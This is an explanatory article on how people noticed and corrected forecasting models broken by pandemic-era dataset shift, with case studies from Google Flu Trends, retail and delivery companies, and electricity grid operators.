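# How people caught and corrected failing prediction models during the COVID-19 pandemic

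## Shifted models, and what counts as a person catching one

In the first months of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic changed what people bought, where they worked, how they paid their debts and why they went to hospital. Power companies kept using prediction models to plan the next day's electricity, shops to order stock, banks to score borrowers, and hospitals to flag patients who might get worse. Governments soon used others to project infections and deaths. Many of these models were built on pre-pandemic data, and some failed badly. Sometimes a person noticed and stepped in. Human checking is a standard safeguard for such models, so it matters beyond the pandemic how often and how quickly people stepped in, and whether it helped.

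A prediction model is a rule that turns known facts about a case into an estimate of something unknown. People usually don't write the whole rule by hand. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) describes machine learning as software using past cases with recorded inputs and outcomes to work out a function from one to the other, which people then apply to new cases. This works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. *Shift Happens* (2021) formally defines shift as a difference between the old and new data in the joint probability P(X, Y), which is how often each combination of inputs X and outcome Y occurs.

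### Three kinds of shift

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. The paper distinguishes changes in the inputs, in how often the outcome occurs, and in the link between inputs and outcome. In an invented example, a clinic's model estimates a patient's chance of pneumonia from age, temperature and cough.

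Suppose that in March people with mild coughs start staying at home. The patients who still come are older and more feverish than those in the old records, but a 70-year-old with a given fever and cough is as likely to have pneumonia as before, so only the inputs have changed. Now suppose instead that a wave of infection raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 10% to 30%, while those who have it show the same ages, fevers and coughs that pneumonia patients always did. In this case, the change is in how common the outcome is. Or suppose the new virus causes pneumonia in people with a slight temperature and a dry cough, symptoms that used to mean a cold. Then the link between inputs and outcome has changed.

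Each kind of change needs a different response. If only the inputs have changed, the function may still be sound, though more patients may cross the threshold for treatment, and the clinic may be using it on kinds of patient that were rare in the old records. If only the frequency has changed, the model's odds can be corrected with Bayes' theorem, by multiplying them by the new overall odds of the outcome divided by the old. A patient whom the clinic's model puts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should now be at about 49%. If the link has changed, no such formula exists. *Shift Happens* describes the difficulty as the relationship having changed in some unknown way. Somebody has to gather new outcomes and learn the relationship again.

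Real events usually involve more than one of the three kinds of shift. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccination, which made the disease less common and also changed the relation between infection and death. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, it is impossible to distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the outcome's frequency from data alone.

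A worse score doesn't prove that a model has got worse either. Suppose the clinic's model flags 80% of pneumonia patients and, wrongly, 5% of everyone else. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, 64% of the flags are right. When that share drops to 2%, only 25% are right, though the model separates the two groups as well as before. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that such measures can cause false alarms for this reason.

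A model can keep ranking patients in the right order (good discrimination) while the percentages it predicts become less accurate (poor calibration). Guo and colleagues found 15 clinical studies that tried to repair models after a shift over time. Calibration had worsened in all 11 studies that checked it, while discrimination had worsened in only 3 of the 12 that checked it. Someone who checks only whether the sickest patients are ranked highest could miss most of this decline.

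### The wait for outcomes

To show that a model has gone wrong, someone normally has to compare its predictions with what happened. The feedback delay is the time between a prediction and the outcome that shows whether it was right.

Operators can start checking a forecast of tomorrow's hourly electricity demand within hours, soon after the first forecast hour ends. Forecasts of epidemic deaths take weeks to check, because people fall ill some time after infection, die some time after that, and officials need time to record the deaths. Loan predictions can take a year or more, since a borrower may pay for many months before stopping. Lenders also never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, which Prati and de Faria describe as censoring by the model's own decisions.

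Faster software does not shorten the wait for outcomes. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) includes a small demonstration with 100,000 artificial cases and three abrupt changes in the data. When the outcomes arrived 10,000 cases late, the alarms came roughly 10,000 cases late too. In the meantime, accuracy spent longer below 50%, the score a coin toss would get.

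A program that watches only the inputs doesn't have to wait for outcomes. But according to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), it can detect only changes that show up in those inputs. If the invented clinic sees the usual number of dry coughs, but those coughs now mean pneumonia, the program can't detect the change.

People face the same delay, but they may know things that are not in the data, such as that schools have closed or that banks are letting borrowers skip payments. This gives them good reason to distrust a model early, but they still can't tell how far off it is, and often not even in which direction.

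Before 2020, people relied a good deal on this advantage. A forecaster, loan officer or nurse usually stood between the model and the decision, and could set the output aside when it looked wrong. *Advances in and the Applicability of Machine Learning-Based Screening and Early Detection*, a 2022 primer on cancer screening, still assumes that practitioners can adapt to changing conditions subconsciously, while models need close monitoring and periodic updates. An influenza pandemic had already tested a similar assumption.

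### Google Flu Trends and the 2009 pandemic

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its estimates lagged by about a day, compared with one to two weeks for the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Google's engineers compiled weekly counts of 50 million common search queries and used software to select the 45 that best tracked the CDC's figures. They then fitted a straight line on the log-odds scale: log(I / (1 − I)) = a + b × log(Q / (1 − Q)), where I is the share of visits for flu-like illness and Q is the share of searches that were flu-related. All the outbreaks in the data used to build the model were seasonal flu.

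Lyn Finelli of the CDC described the plan for human review in CIDRAP News' *Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity*. Staff would look at the estimates daily or several times a week, discuss any signals with Google and alert health departments. This procedure started from a signal, so it was poorly suited to catching a model's failure to give one.

Some outsiders had warned that this could happen. Olson, Baer and colleagues wrote *Searching for better flu surveillance?* on behalf of a group of state and local health departments. It was a response to Flu Trends' developers, with whom they had shared a draft in January 2009. They argued that the model might fit flu peaks and quiet periods too closely and so miss the early waves. They also objected that health officials could not investigate a rise in searches the way they could a rise in emergency visits.

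The new H1N1 virus, swine flu, reached the news that April. On the 27th Google was still reporting low flu activity, according to InformationWeek's *Google Tracking System Suggests Swine Flu Is Spreading*. Two days later, after inquiries from public health officials, Google released an experimental version for Mexico (Google, 2009). So the company knew about the outbreak within days, but it left the US model unchanged.

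Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) later found, in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, that the national estimates from May to August stayed below the level expected with no epidemic. The excess illness they implied was 30 to 40 times too low. In New York City, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency visits, while the Flu Trends estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

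Health officials found the mismatch soon after the virus spread by comparing the estimates with their own local records. New York's emergency-department data lagged by about one day, so these outsiders could check the estimates with almost no delay. By September, public figures clearly showed the gap. *U.S. Flu Forecasts* (2009), which an independent forecaster produced on 16 September, put the Flu Trends estimate for one recent week at 0.83%, against the CDC's 3.55%. The forecaster corrected for the gap by adding only the week-to-week changes from Flu Trends to the latest CDC level, which gave 4.7% and 5.1% for the next two weeks.

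Google replaced the model on 24 September, about five months after the outbreak became news. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), who worked at Google and the CDC, call this a planned annual update in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, so it isn't clear that anyone's discovery of the error hastened it. The engineers refitted the model with data from the pandemic's first months and went from about 40 search terms to about 160. The link between illness and searching had changed, and people had searched for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia less than the old pattern implied. Terms about complications therefore fell from 48% of the search volume to 17%, while terms about flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69%.

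Sources disagree about how much of the repair was human judgment. Cook and colleagues describe the same basic method with a wider pool of terms, whereas Santillana (2014) objected that the choice of which terms to exclude was based on investigators' opinion. Google's public account gave little detail. In *Google Flu Trends expands to 16 additional countries* (2009), Google engineers Mohebbi and Vanderkam cited a 0.92 correlation with official data for the previous season and did not mention the missed spring wave.

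Correlation was the wrong measure anyway, because it only shows whether two lines rise and fall together. A line at a tenth of the right height can still score perfectly. Cook and colleagues found that the old model's correlation in the first wave was only 0.29, excluding two weeks of heavy media coverage. Olson and colleagues, counting from 26 April, found a close national fit on the same kind of measure (R² of 0.91) during months when the estimates missed nearly all the excess illness.

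The new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the spring wave, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because its builders had fitted the model to that wave. The autumn wave was a real test. Nationally the estimates followed the CDC's figures closely, though they understated the excess by about a quarter, and in New York City they peaked three weeks early. In the 2012/13 season, the estimates of excess illness were instead two to three times too high. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that Flu Trends had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and that a simple projection from old CDC figures had a smaller average error (0.311 against 0.486). They suspected that changes Google made to its search engine, such as suggested search terms, contributed more to the errors than media panic did. Google stopped publishing the estimates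 in 2015.

### Five questions for each case

"A human caught it" is too loose a description of what happened in 2009. Google's staff knew early that the world had changed. Health officials then established that the estimates were wrong, which is what catching a shifted model amounts to, and they were not the people who could change it. The change itself was an override, meaning a human decision to change, replace, pause or ignore a model's output. Five questions keep these things apart:

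1. Who noticed first? It may have been the people running the model, an automatic alarm, outsiders, or nobody until the damage showed. For Flu Trends it was outsiders.
2. How long did detection take, counted from the shift? For local officials, apparently not long.
3. How long did the override take? About five months from the first news.
4. Did it improve results, compared with leaving the model alone or applying a simple automatic fix? In autumn 2009 it did, nationally. The later overestimates make the longer record much worse.
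5. How good is the evidence? Here it is fairly strong, because the model's makers and its critics both found that it underestimated the pandemic. The yardstick was imperfect, though: people with mild symptoms seem to have gone to the doctor more readily that spring, which would raise the official figures.

### What kind of test 2020 was

The pandemic came close to breaking hundreds of working models in the same month, which no researcher could reasonably do to study who notices. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, define a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure. Bauman and Crane (2026), in *Natural experiments in the built environment*, count catastrophic weather among the examples. The shock of 2020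 came from outside the models and affected them whatever their quality. It also has a rough starting date, so we can measure how long people took to react, and it affected models with very different feedback delays.

It fits the definition poorly in one respect, because nearly every model in these fields was affected. Most studies can therefore only compare before with after, and Craig and colleagues say the weakness of that design is its lack of a control group. A better comparison would be the same model in the same months with nobody reviewing it. Without that, a forecaster who intervenes in April may get credit for a recovery in May that routine refitting would have brought anyway.

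The record also overrepresents failures that somebody noticed and thought worth writing up, like the sepsis alerts that nurses at the University of Michigan reported in April 2020. A model that became inaccurate without anyone noticing and later recovered may have left no trace, unless researchers looked for the error years afterwards or ran drift detectors (software that flags when a model's data or errors depart from their usual pattern) on the old data.

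The biggest weakness of the evidence from 2020 is that everyone had been told conditions had changed, so no operator needed a statistical test to find out. Rotalinti and colleagues class the pandemic as an exceptional cause of shift rather than a routine one, and note that gradual shifts may take five to ten years. With Flu Trends, officials almost immediately spotted the 2009 failure, which came with headlines, while the overestimates that began in 2011 got little public attention until 2013. Two episodes are limited evidence, and 2020 had its own difficulties, with overworked staff and many models failing together. But noticing that something had changed was about as easy in 2020 as it ever is. Success in 2020 is therefore weak evidence that people would catch a slow, unannounced shift, and a failure to notice is stronger evidence that they would miss one.

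## February to May 2020: retail and delivery forecasts

Customers of shops and delivery companies began stocking up before most governments acted. *The impact of COVID-19 on the UK fresh food supply chain* (Mitchell, Maull and colleagues, 2020) found that British sales of canned tomatoes were already rising in the week ending 1 March, about three weeks before the lockdown. Two weeks later shoppers were spending twice as much on them as a year earlier, and the rush was fading by the time the government announced the lockdown. In many shops, software decided how much of each product to order without needing a person's approval.

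### From sales history to an order

An ordering program starts from a record of what each shop has sold, usually along with prices, promotions and the time of year. It uses this to predict how much of each product the shop will sell in the period the next order must cover. It adds a buffer in case sales are higher than predicted, subtracts the stock the shop already has, rounds to whole cases and sends the order. There are far too many forecasts for people to check one by one. Amazon says its system forecasts demand for more than 400 million products each day. Mitchell and colleagues report that most large British retailers order this way too, and that supermarkets strictly control changes to the orders.

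Panic buying changes the link between a forecast's inputs and its outcome, because the same sales history is now followed by a very different week. Forecasters can often check a prediction against actual sales within a day or a week, but once a product sells out, the sales figures are limited by the shop's stock and understate demand by an unknown amount.

Suppose a shop normally sells 100 loaves of bread a week. Its program orders the average of the last three weeks' sales plus a 20% buffer, and the shop throws away what it doesn't sell. Panic buying doubles demand in weeks 2 and 3. In weeks 4 and 5, people eat the bread in their freezers and buy less than usual.

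| Week | Loaves customers want | Loaves ordered | Loaves sold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 20 left over |
| 2 | 200 | 120 | 120 | 80 short |
| 3 | 200 | 128 | 128 | 72 short |
| 4 | 80 | 139 | 80 | 59 left over |
| 5 | 80 | 131 | 80 | 51 left over |
| 6 | 100 | 115 | 100 | 15 left over |

The order barely rises in week 3, partly because two ordinary weeks are still in the average and partly because the shop ran out in week 2, so its records show 120 sales rather than 200. The order peaks in week 4, just as demand falls. This second mistake would have been worse if the shop had found enough bread for everyone, because the records would then show two weeks of 200 sales and the program would order 200 loaves for a week when people want 80.

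Averaging over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem. If the program used only the previous week's sales, its order would be better in week 3, at 144 loaves, but much worse in week 4, at 173, before falling to 96 in week 5. In SupplyChainBrain's *AI Allows Walmart to 'Even Anticipate' Changes in Supply Chain*, a Walmart executive describes basing plans on the previous year's purchases as typical. Such a plan has the same problem, with a longer delay. It misses the panic entirely and then, unless someone corrects the data, predicts another one twelve months later.

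So a person watching the bakery shelf has two chances to help, which call for opposite actions. The news makes the first fairly obvious, but the second requires guessing when the panic will end.

### Amazon and the sauce supplier

*Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Heaven, 2020), published in MIT Technology Review on 11 May 2020, is the best-known early report on such failures. The article described how pandemic products filled Amazon's top ten search terms in several countries in under a week at the end of February, displacing products such as phone cases and Lego. The data came from Nozzle, a London consultancy that advises Amazon sellers on advertising.

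Nozzle's chief executive, Rael Cline, also described Amazon's apparent response. Amazon normally favours sellers who store their goods in its warehouses, but Cline said its algorithms now appeared more likely to promote sellers who handled their own deliveries, which would take pressure off the warehouses. Heaven adds that such a change would be hard to make without manual intervention. This is an outsider's inference from search results, with no figures or exact date, and we don't know from it who inside Amazon noticed a problem. The change may not have been a repair of a failed model, because a company with full warehouses could change its rankings for that reason alone, however good its demand forecasts were.

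Amazon's own later accounts don't identify who first saw that the forecasts were off. Yan Xia, an Amazon scientist, recalled in an article by Amazon that the company had used a tool for managing warehouse capacity in perhaps two countries for eight weeks a year, around the holidays. During the pandemic it used the tool in about a dozen countries all year round. The article credits this preparation with getting the company through, as does an Amazon executive in Northwestern University's *How Amazon Moved Faster Than Ever During the Pandemic* (2021), who could not imagine having managed without machine learning. Customers did notice problems in March, when, according to Gizmodo, bottled water and toilet paper ran short and one- and two-day deliveries came several days late.

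There is even less evidence about the sauce supplier. Heaven reports that a company supplying sauces and condiments to retailers in India needed help when bulk orders made its automated inventory system's predictions fail. Heaven's source is Rajeev Sharma of Pactera Edge, a consultancy that sells this kind of help, who said the system hadn't been trained on such a spike in orders. Heaven doesn't name the supplier or say when the trouble began, how large the errors were, who noticed them or whether the repair worked. The report establishes only that a firm with a failing forecast asked for help, though people often cite the case as an example of humans rescuing a model.

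The same article describes a model that mostly held up. Featurespace, a company that detects card fraud, had to adjust its model only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. Its founder, who had an interest in presenting the product well, said people were spending in fewer ways than before, but familiar ones, so little of what they did looked suspicious.

### Instacart shortens its memory

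Instacart is a North American grocery delivery company whose workers, called shoppers, collect customers' orders from other companies' stores. It uses a model to predict how likely each item is to be on the shelf when the shopper arrives. Shoppers mark every item as found or not found, so Instacart can compare its predictions with the results within hours.

*How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that a measure of how many items shoppers found began falling in mid-March and went from 93% to 61%. The drop alerted Instacart's engineers, though shoppers standing in front of empty shelves must have known about the shortages earlier. It seems to have been the technical staff's first sign of the problem, but Vanian doesn't say whether it set off an automatic alarm or somebody noticed it on a chart.

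The engineers cut the records used to fit the model from several weeks to ten days at most. They also recalculated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours and retuned the model's settings. Mark Schaaf, Instacart's chief technology officer, gave slightly different details in the company's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*. He said that the share of items found had already dropped by nearly 30% at the beginning of March, that the engineers cut the history from 30 days to a week or even three days, and that the switch to hourly runs doubled their frequency rather than tripling it.

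Neither account gives a date for the change. But Schaaf mentions that the app was hiding baking yeast from search results in early April because of the improved predictions, so at least part of the repair took about a month or less.

By 9 June the share of items found was back to about 85%. That may reflect a better model, but the share is a poor measure of the model's performance because it falls when shelves empty and rises when stores restock, whether or not anyone changes the software. Instacart had also passed on stores' purchase limits to its customers, which would leave more stock for other shoppers.

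Instacart can raise the share of ordered items that shoppers find without improving its predictions. In a later account, the company explains that it shows customers only items whose predicted availability is above a threshold. If it raises the threshold from 50% to 70%, for example, customers see fewer products and shoppers find more of what customers order. Staff can make this override quickly and with little work, while the model still needs many new observations to adapt to an abrupt change. The drawback is that some customers never see products that are in the store. Instacart also confirms that the gap between predicted and actual availability widened during the pandemic, so the model itself had got worse. It is unknown how much of the recovery came from fixing the model.

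### DoorDash lengthens its memory

DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals, published the most detailed account, *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020), on 15 September. Cai wrote it after a summer internship there. The company's model predicts the number of orders in each region for each half-hour, so that DoorDash can offer drivers extra pay where it expects to need them.

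Too few drivers make food late, and too many leave some drivers waiting unpaid, so the model penalizes the two kinds of error differently. If the forecast is f and actual demand is d, the penalty is the larger of τ(f − d) and (1 − τ)(d − f), where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineers choose. With τ = 0.2, each order the forecast falls short is penalized four times as heavily as each order it overshoots, and the best forecast is the level that demand exceeds only one time in five. To check whether the model was on target, DoorDash calculated the share of orders that came from regions and half-hours where the forecast had been above demand, and aimed to keep that share within a set range.

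The model had been fitted to data in which people ate out more from March to May. When restrictions closed dining rooms, it severely underpredicted delivery demand. Its performance recovered before anyone retrained it. Cai attributes this to the model having some ability to adapt, which makes sense because its inputs included demand from recent days and weeks. If someone had overridden the forecasts in those weeks, people would probably have attributed the recovery to the override.

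DoorDash decided to retrain anyway, to see whether the new data would help. Cai doesn't say when the company decided this, who first noticed the underprediction, or how. The company evidently had a chart that would have shown it, but that doesn't mean anyone read the chart.

In a three-week test, the old model was within its target range 67% of the time and the retrained one 95%. Both models were tested on the same weeks, which makes this a better comparison than most accounts from 2020 offer. But it doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting for the pandemic, because Cai also made changes that might have helped in any year. He changed how the model represented the day of the week and the time until the next meal, and aimed it at the middle of the target range rather than the top. The retrained model also came late. In mid-September, about six months after the restrictions began,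 DoorDash was using it for half of its predictions and was still checking its effect on the business.

Cai improved the forecasts by extending the history from eight weeks to a full year; Instacart had done the opposite. Cai also tried using less pre-pandemic data, which seemed bound to mislead the model, and separately tried thinning out the data from the chaotic first weeks of the pandemic. Each of these changes either made no difference or made the forecasts worse.

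Both choices may have been right. Instacart had to know what was on a shelf that afternoon, and a record from February helped little with that. DoorDash's model already received recent demand as an input, so it could learn regular patterns from older data without being tied to the old level of demand. Even so, people who knew that the world had changed still guessed wrong about what to do with the data, and found out only by testing. They had also worried, with some reason, about predicting too much, since models that Cai fitted to pandemic data tended to project further growth and overshoot.

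### Supermarket orders that nobody stopped

Companies seldom publish accounts of problems they missed, but Mitchell and colleagues interviewed 23 unnamed organisations in and around the British fresh food trade. One supplier that buys produce internationally said orders ran at 120% for the first 18 days of the epidemic and then suddenly "dropped to zero".

According to the supplier, supermarket buyers had left the ordering programs to run by themselves. The programs kept ordering more than customers were buying, and the buyers started changing orders by hand only after waste had piled up in the supermarkets. It isn't clear whether the programs or the buyers caused the fall to zero. Because of the swing, the supplier's waste bill was twice the normal level, and it stopped trusting its customers' orders. It adjusted them from experience and eventually "ran our own plan".

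People stepped in after about two and a half weeks, when the damage had already been done. This may have cut the supermarkets' own waste, but it moved part of the problem to someone else. The supplier was describing its customers' mistakes, and Mitchell and colleagues don't report the supermarkets' side. But the supplier had no software or consulting to promote, and the researchers say this was not an isolated example.

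Sales records show that shoppers bought 46% more fresh vegetables by volume in the week ending 22 March than a year before. A week later, sales in several categories were slightly below the 2019 level. Broccoli sales rose 34% in one week and fell 21% the next, but the total over twelve weeks was the same as in 2019. A planner who ignored the pandemic would have ordered the right total amount of broccoli but the wrong amount in both of those weeks. Fresh vegetables last only 4 to 10 days in a shop, so a correct twelve-week total would have been of little use.

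Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Retail Analytics in the New Normal*, likewise write that retailers often recognise unusual demand too late to do much. Purchase limits per customer, for example, work best while there is still stock to share out. They cite a more successful case, the Chinese retailer JD.com, where automated planning reportedly raised the share of products in stock by 50% in February 2020. However, they don't explain what this increase is measured against, and the paper is largely an argument for retailers to adopt more of this technology.

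### Planners take over

*Post-script*, a review written in September 2021 by the forecasting researchers Fildes, Kolassa and Ma, concludes that human judgment inevitably replaced model forecasts for many products in the first phase of the pandemic. The researchers saw no automatic alternative for an event this dramatic. Like the supermarket buyers who came in late, planners elsewhere made judgmental adjustments, which means they changed forecast numbers by hand.

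*The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don't work* (The Verge, 27 April 2020) names Walmart among the companies whose ordering forecasts the pandemic had disrupted. One supply-chain analyst told The Verge that firms now needed planners who would question whether a projection was believable. The clothing company Stitch Fix already had people in that role, because its software recommends clothes to stylists, who decide what to send. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reports that sales of leggings and similar clothes rose 350% in one quarter, and that stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes because the algorithms were "out of the loop". This account comes from the company's director of data science, who spoke at a public event and gave no measure of how well the stylists guessed.

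Fildes and colleagues could not determine whether planners' judgment generally beat the models in those months. They found no published research on how COVID-19 affected forecasting at individual retailers, and they suspect that retail forecasters were too busy to work with academics. They mention the online furniture seller Wayfair, which combined a statistical model with executives' judgment, but the account of it in *Forecasting Demand during COVID* (Alexandrov, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) comes from the team that built the system.

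Fildes and colleagues have reservations about human judgment. They call it dangerous to abandon model forecasts too early, because some patterns, such as seasonality, may persist even when the overall level of sales does not. They also expect planners who combine their own views with a model's to weight the two poorly. Other research compared and scored planners' adjustments. One of the three, Kolassa, worked for the software company SAP, but in the review they are sceptical of vendors who claim their products make human adjustment unnecessary.

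For the second half of the bakery problem, when the records already include the panic, they advise having someone mark the periods that are poor guides to future demand. These include days when a shop was closed or sold out and the rush just before. If the baker marks weeks 2 and 3 as abnormal and the program averages the last ordinary weeks instead, it orders 120 loaves in week 4 rather than 139. Customers want only 80, so the shop wastes 40 loaves instead of 59.

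Other changes, such as the demand for face masks, need different treatment because they may last. For these, a forecaster can add an indicator, a variable set to 1 in pandemic weeks and 0 in others, so that the model estimates the pandemic's effect separately. The forecaster must then decide when to set the indicator back to 0. In the spring of 2020, nobody could know which new habits would last or expect to be told when the others had ended.

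Katz writes in *How we knew COVID was over* that Airbnb's models learned an unusual pattern of cancellations during the worst of the pandemic. After customers' behavior returned to normal, the models kept assuming that pattern through a series of routine refits, each of which looked fine. Staff found the problem only after the forecast had missed in the same direction for so long that someone investigated.

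## March to June 2020: electricity forecasts corrected by hand

Grid operators would have spotted a run of one-sided misses like Airbnb's much sooner, because they can compare measured demand with their forecast every hour. They keep a region's electricity supply equal to its demand from moment to moment. In 2020 they could store very little power compared with what people used, so they had to arrange in advance for the right power plants to be running. They planned this with a day-ahead forecast, which predicts demand for each hour of the next day.

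### What a miss costs, and when operators learn of it

PJM runs the grid in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C. In a 2020 article for the IAEE, an association of energy economists, the economist Dylan Brewer describes how PJM arranges electricity for the next day. Power plants offer electricity for each hour at a minimum price, and local utilities bid for the amount they expect to need. Bidding closes at 10:30 a.m. PJM then accepts offers in order of price, cheapest first, until it has covered demand. The forecast for the last hour of the next day is more than 36 hours old when that hour begins.

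Forecasters predict electricity demand from recent demand, the weather forecast (especially temperature), the hour, the day of the week, the season and any holidays. PJM runs several programs, including three neural networks, and often averages their predictions. Even before 2020, people had some influence over how these predictions were used, because the forecasting team had found that different programs did better on holidays and in extreme weather.

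If the forecast is too low, the grid operator has to buy extra power at short notice and at a higher price. In the worst case, it can't start enough plants in time, and customers lose power. If the forecast is too high, the operator runs more plants than it needs. J.T. Smith of MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, explained in *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'* (Tomich, 2020) that those plants still have to be paid and that customers across the region share the cost.

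Forecasters at ISO New England, which runs the grid in the northeastern corner of the United States, compare demand with their latest forecast throughout the day. If the gap is large, they replace the forecast for all 24 hours.

Even outsiders could measure the errors quickly. Italy shut down nationally about a week before France and two weeks before New York. On 20 March 2020 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation with power companies as members, presented *COVID-19 Impacts and Preparations* (2020). EPRI staff had used public data to calculate that Italy's average day-ahead error was 3.1% in the week after the shutdown, up from 2.2% the week before and 1.9% in the same week of 2019. They thought the forecasts might already be improving.

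In New England, forecasters had noticed by about 23 March that demand was 3% to 5% lower than normal for the weather, according to S&P Global. None of these accounts mentions an automatic alarm, such as a later Spanish test that flags when load forecasts are out of control. Forecasters knew from the news that offices and schools had closed, and within a day they could see the effect on demand in their own data. They didn't know how much of that effect would remain the next day.

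### Forecasting as if nothing had happened, then subtracting

On 31 March, Mike Knowland, who managed forecasting for the grid operator ISO New England, described the override in *Forecasting consumer demand during the COVID-19 pandemic*. To forecast demand for a Monday in March, his team would normally look at earlier Mondays in March with similar weather. That works because people have routines, but the team had no record of routines during a pandemic. So the forecasters first estimated what demand would have been without the pandemic, then adjusted that number by what they had observed over the past days and weeks, and kept adjusting as new readings came in.

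Knowland gives no figures for a particular day, but the calculation could go like this. Suppose the usual model predicted 15,000 megawatts (MW) for 8 a.m. yesterday, and people used only 13,200 MW. Part of the 1,800 MW miss may have come from a milder morning than the weather forecast predicted. To check, the forecaster reruns the model with the actual temperatures and gets 14,500 MW. The weather accounts for 500 MW of the miss, and the remaining 1,300 MW, about 9% of the rerun's figure, is mostly due to the pandemic. If the model predicts 15,200 MW for 8 a.m. tomorrow, the forecaster lowers that by 9%, to about 13,800 MW.

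A backcast runs a pre-pandemic model on actual weather to estimate what demand would have been without the pandemic. California's grid operator, CAISO, used backcasts to track the effect of the state's stay-at-home order on demand, and published the results in *COVID-19 Impacts to California ISO Load & Markets* (2020). The difference between a backcast and actual demand also includes the model's ordinary error, so CAISO attributed it to the pandemic only because it was outside the normal range.

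From late March to late July, weekday demand in California was on average 2.4% below the backcast, and up to 5.0% below it in peak hours. At weekends the average gap was 1.1%. Forecasters need more detail than these averages provide, because the gap varied with the time of day. The largest reductions came in the morning and around midday. On hot days in May, evening demand hardly fell. By July, demand ranged from 3.5% below the backcast in some hours to 2.0% above it in others.

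In ISO New England's *Checking in on consumer demand during the pandemic*, Knowland similarly reported after five months that demand on hot, humid days was as high as he would have expected without the pandemic, or higher. He attributed this to people running air conditioners at home while shops and offices reopened with some of their staff. Lowering the forecast by 3% to 5% was about right in April but would have made it less accurate on a hot July afternoon. Knowland said that each new season brought new problems.

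This kind of override is fast because it needs only the existing model and a few days of readings. New England's forecasters were using it within about two weeks of the first closures. But its effect on accuracy is unknown. From mid-May, New England's operator published a weekly comparison of actual demand with the demand it would have expected without the pandemic. This shows how much people's habits had changed, but not how accurate the adjusted forecasts were or how accurate they would have been without the adjustments. California's operator said it was continuing to fine-tune its models, but it didn't report errors from before and after its changes either.

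### New York's errors, and who reduced them

Economists have drawn opposite conclusions from the error figures for New York's forecasts. The state's grid operator, NYISO, combines neural networks and regression models that use weather forecasts and recent demand. David Benatia compared its day-ahead forecasts with actual demand in an article for the IAEE Energy Forum (2020). He also built his own neural network to estimate normal demand, as a backcast does. It used the actual weather but no demand figures from the previous two months, so it also shows how badly a model would have done without any information about the lockdown.

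The table gives Benatia's statewide errors in megawatts. Each is a root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss and so gives large misses more weight than small ones.

| Period | NYISO's forecast | Benatia's model, without recent demand |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of hours from 2013 to mid-March 2020 | 666 | 429 |
| 16–22 March (schools closed) | 326 | 952 |
| 23–29 March (first lockdown week) | 695 | 1,397 |
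| 30 March–5 April | 588 | 1,309 |
| 6–12 April | 579 | 1,312 |

Benatia wrote that forecast errors had surged in the first weeks of the lockdown. NYISO's error did more than double between the week of the school closures and the first lockdown week. But the earlier week's error was unusually low, at less than half the long-run figure of 666 MW, even though Benatia estimates that demand was already 5% below normal. The error was only slightly above the long-run figure in the first lockdown week and below it in the next two. The long-run figure includes summers, when demand is higher and the same percentage error makes a bigger miss in megawatts. An average for earlier Marches would be a fairer comparison, but the article doesn't give one.

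The right-hand column shows that the model without recent demand missed by 1,300 to 1,400 MW in the lockdown weeks, about three times its usual error. NYISO's forecasts missed by at most half as much, even though they used predicted weather and Benatia's model used actual weather. Something in NYISO's procedure was removing a large part of the error.

Either the staff or the software could have made the correction. Benatia credits the algorithm with adapting quickly, but also writes that "manual adjustments are required to prevent systematic deviations". In early April, NYISO said in *COVID-19 and the Electric Grid* that its experts were developing new forecasts and would refine them as more data came in. Both explanations fit the table equally well, because the staff and the software were working from the same evidence. Suppose the algorithm predicts 18,000 MW and a forecaster lowers this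 to 17,000. The next day, with another day of low demand in its data, the algorithm predicts 17,100, and the forecaster leaves it alone. The published forecasts would be 17,000 and 17,100, with no sign that a person produced the first and a program the second.

To separate them, NYISO would have to publish the algorithm's unaltered predictions. By late June it was at least running two versions. In *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions*, NYISO staff members Alonge and Edelson (2020) showed a separate "COVID Model" next to the one in regular use and listed extra rounds of training among the changes they had made.

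Benatia's first article concluded that the models had adjusted within a couple of weeks and that the economic damage was limited. Three years later, *Reaching New Lows*, which he wrote with Gingras, contradicted much of this. It reports that abnormally large forecast errors had significantly undermined the efficiency of New York's system. The forecasting algorithm had adjusted slowly, and for months its predictions were too high and its errors more erratic. From March to July 2020, New York had to balance 72% more power at short notice, on average. Benatia and Gingras put the extra cost at $12 million, an increase of 46%.

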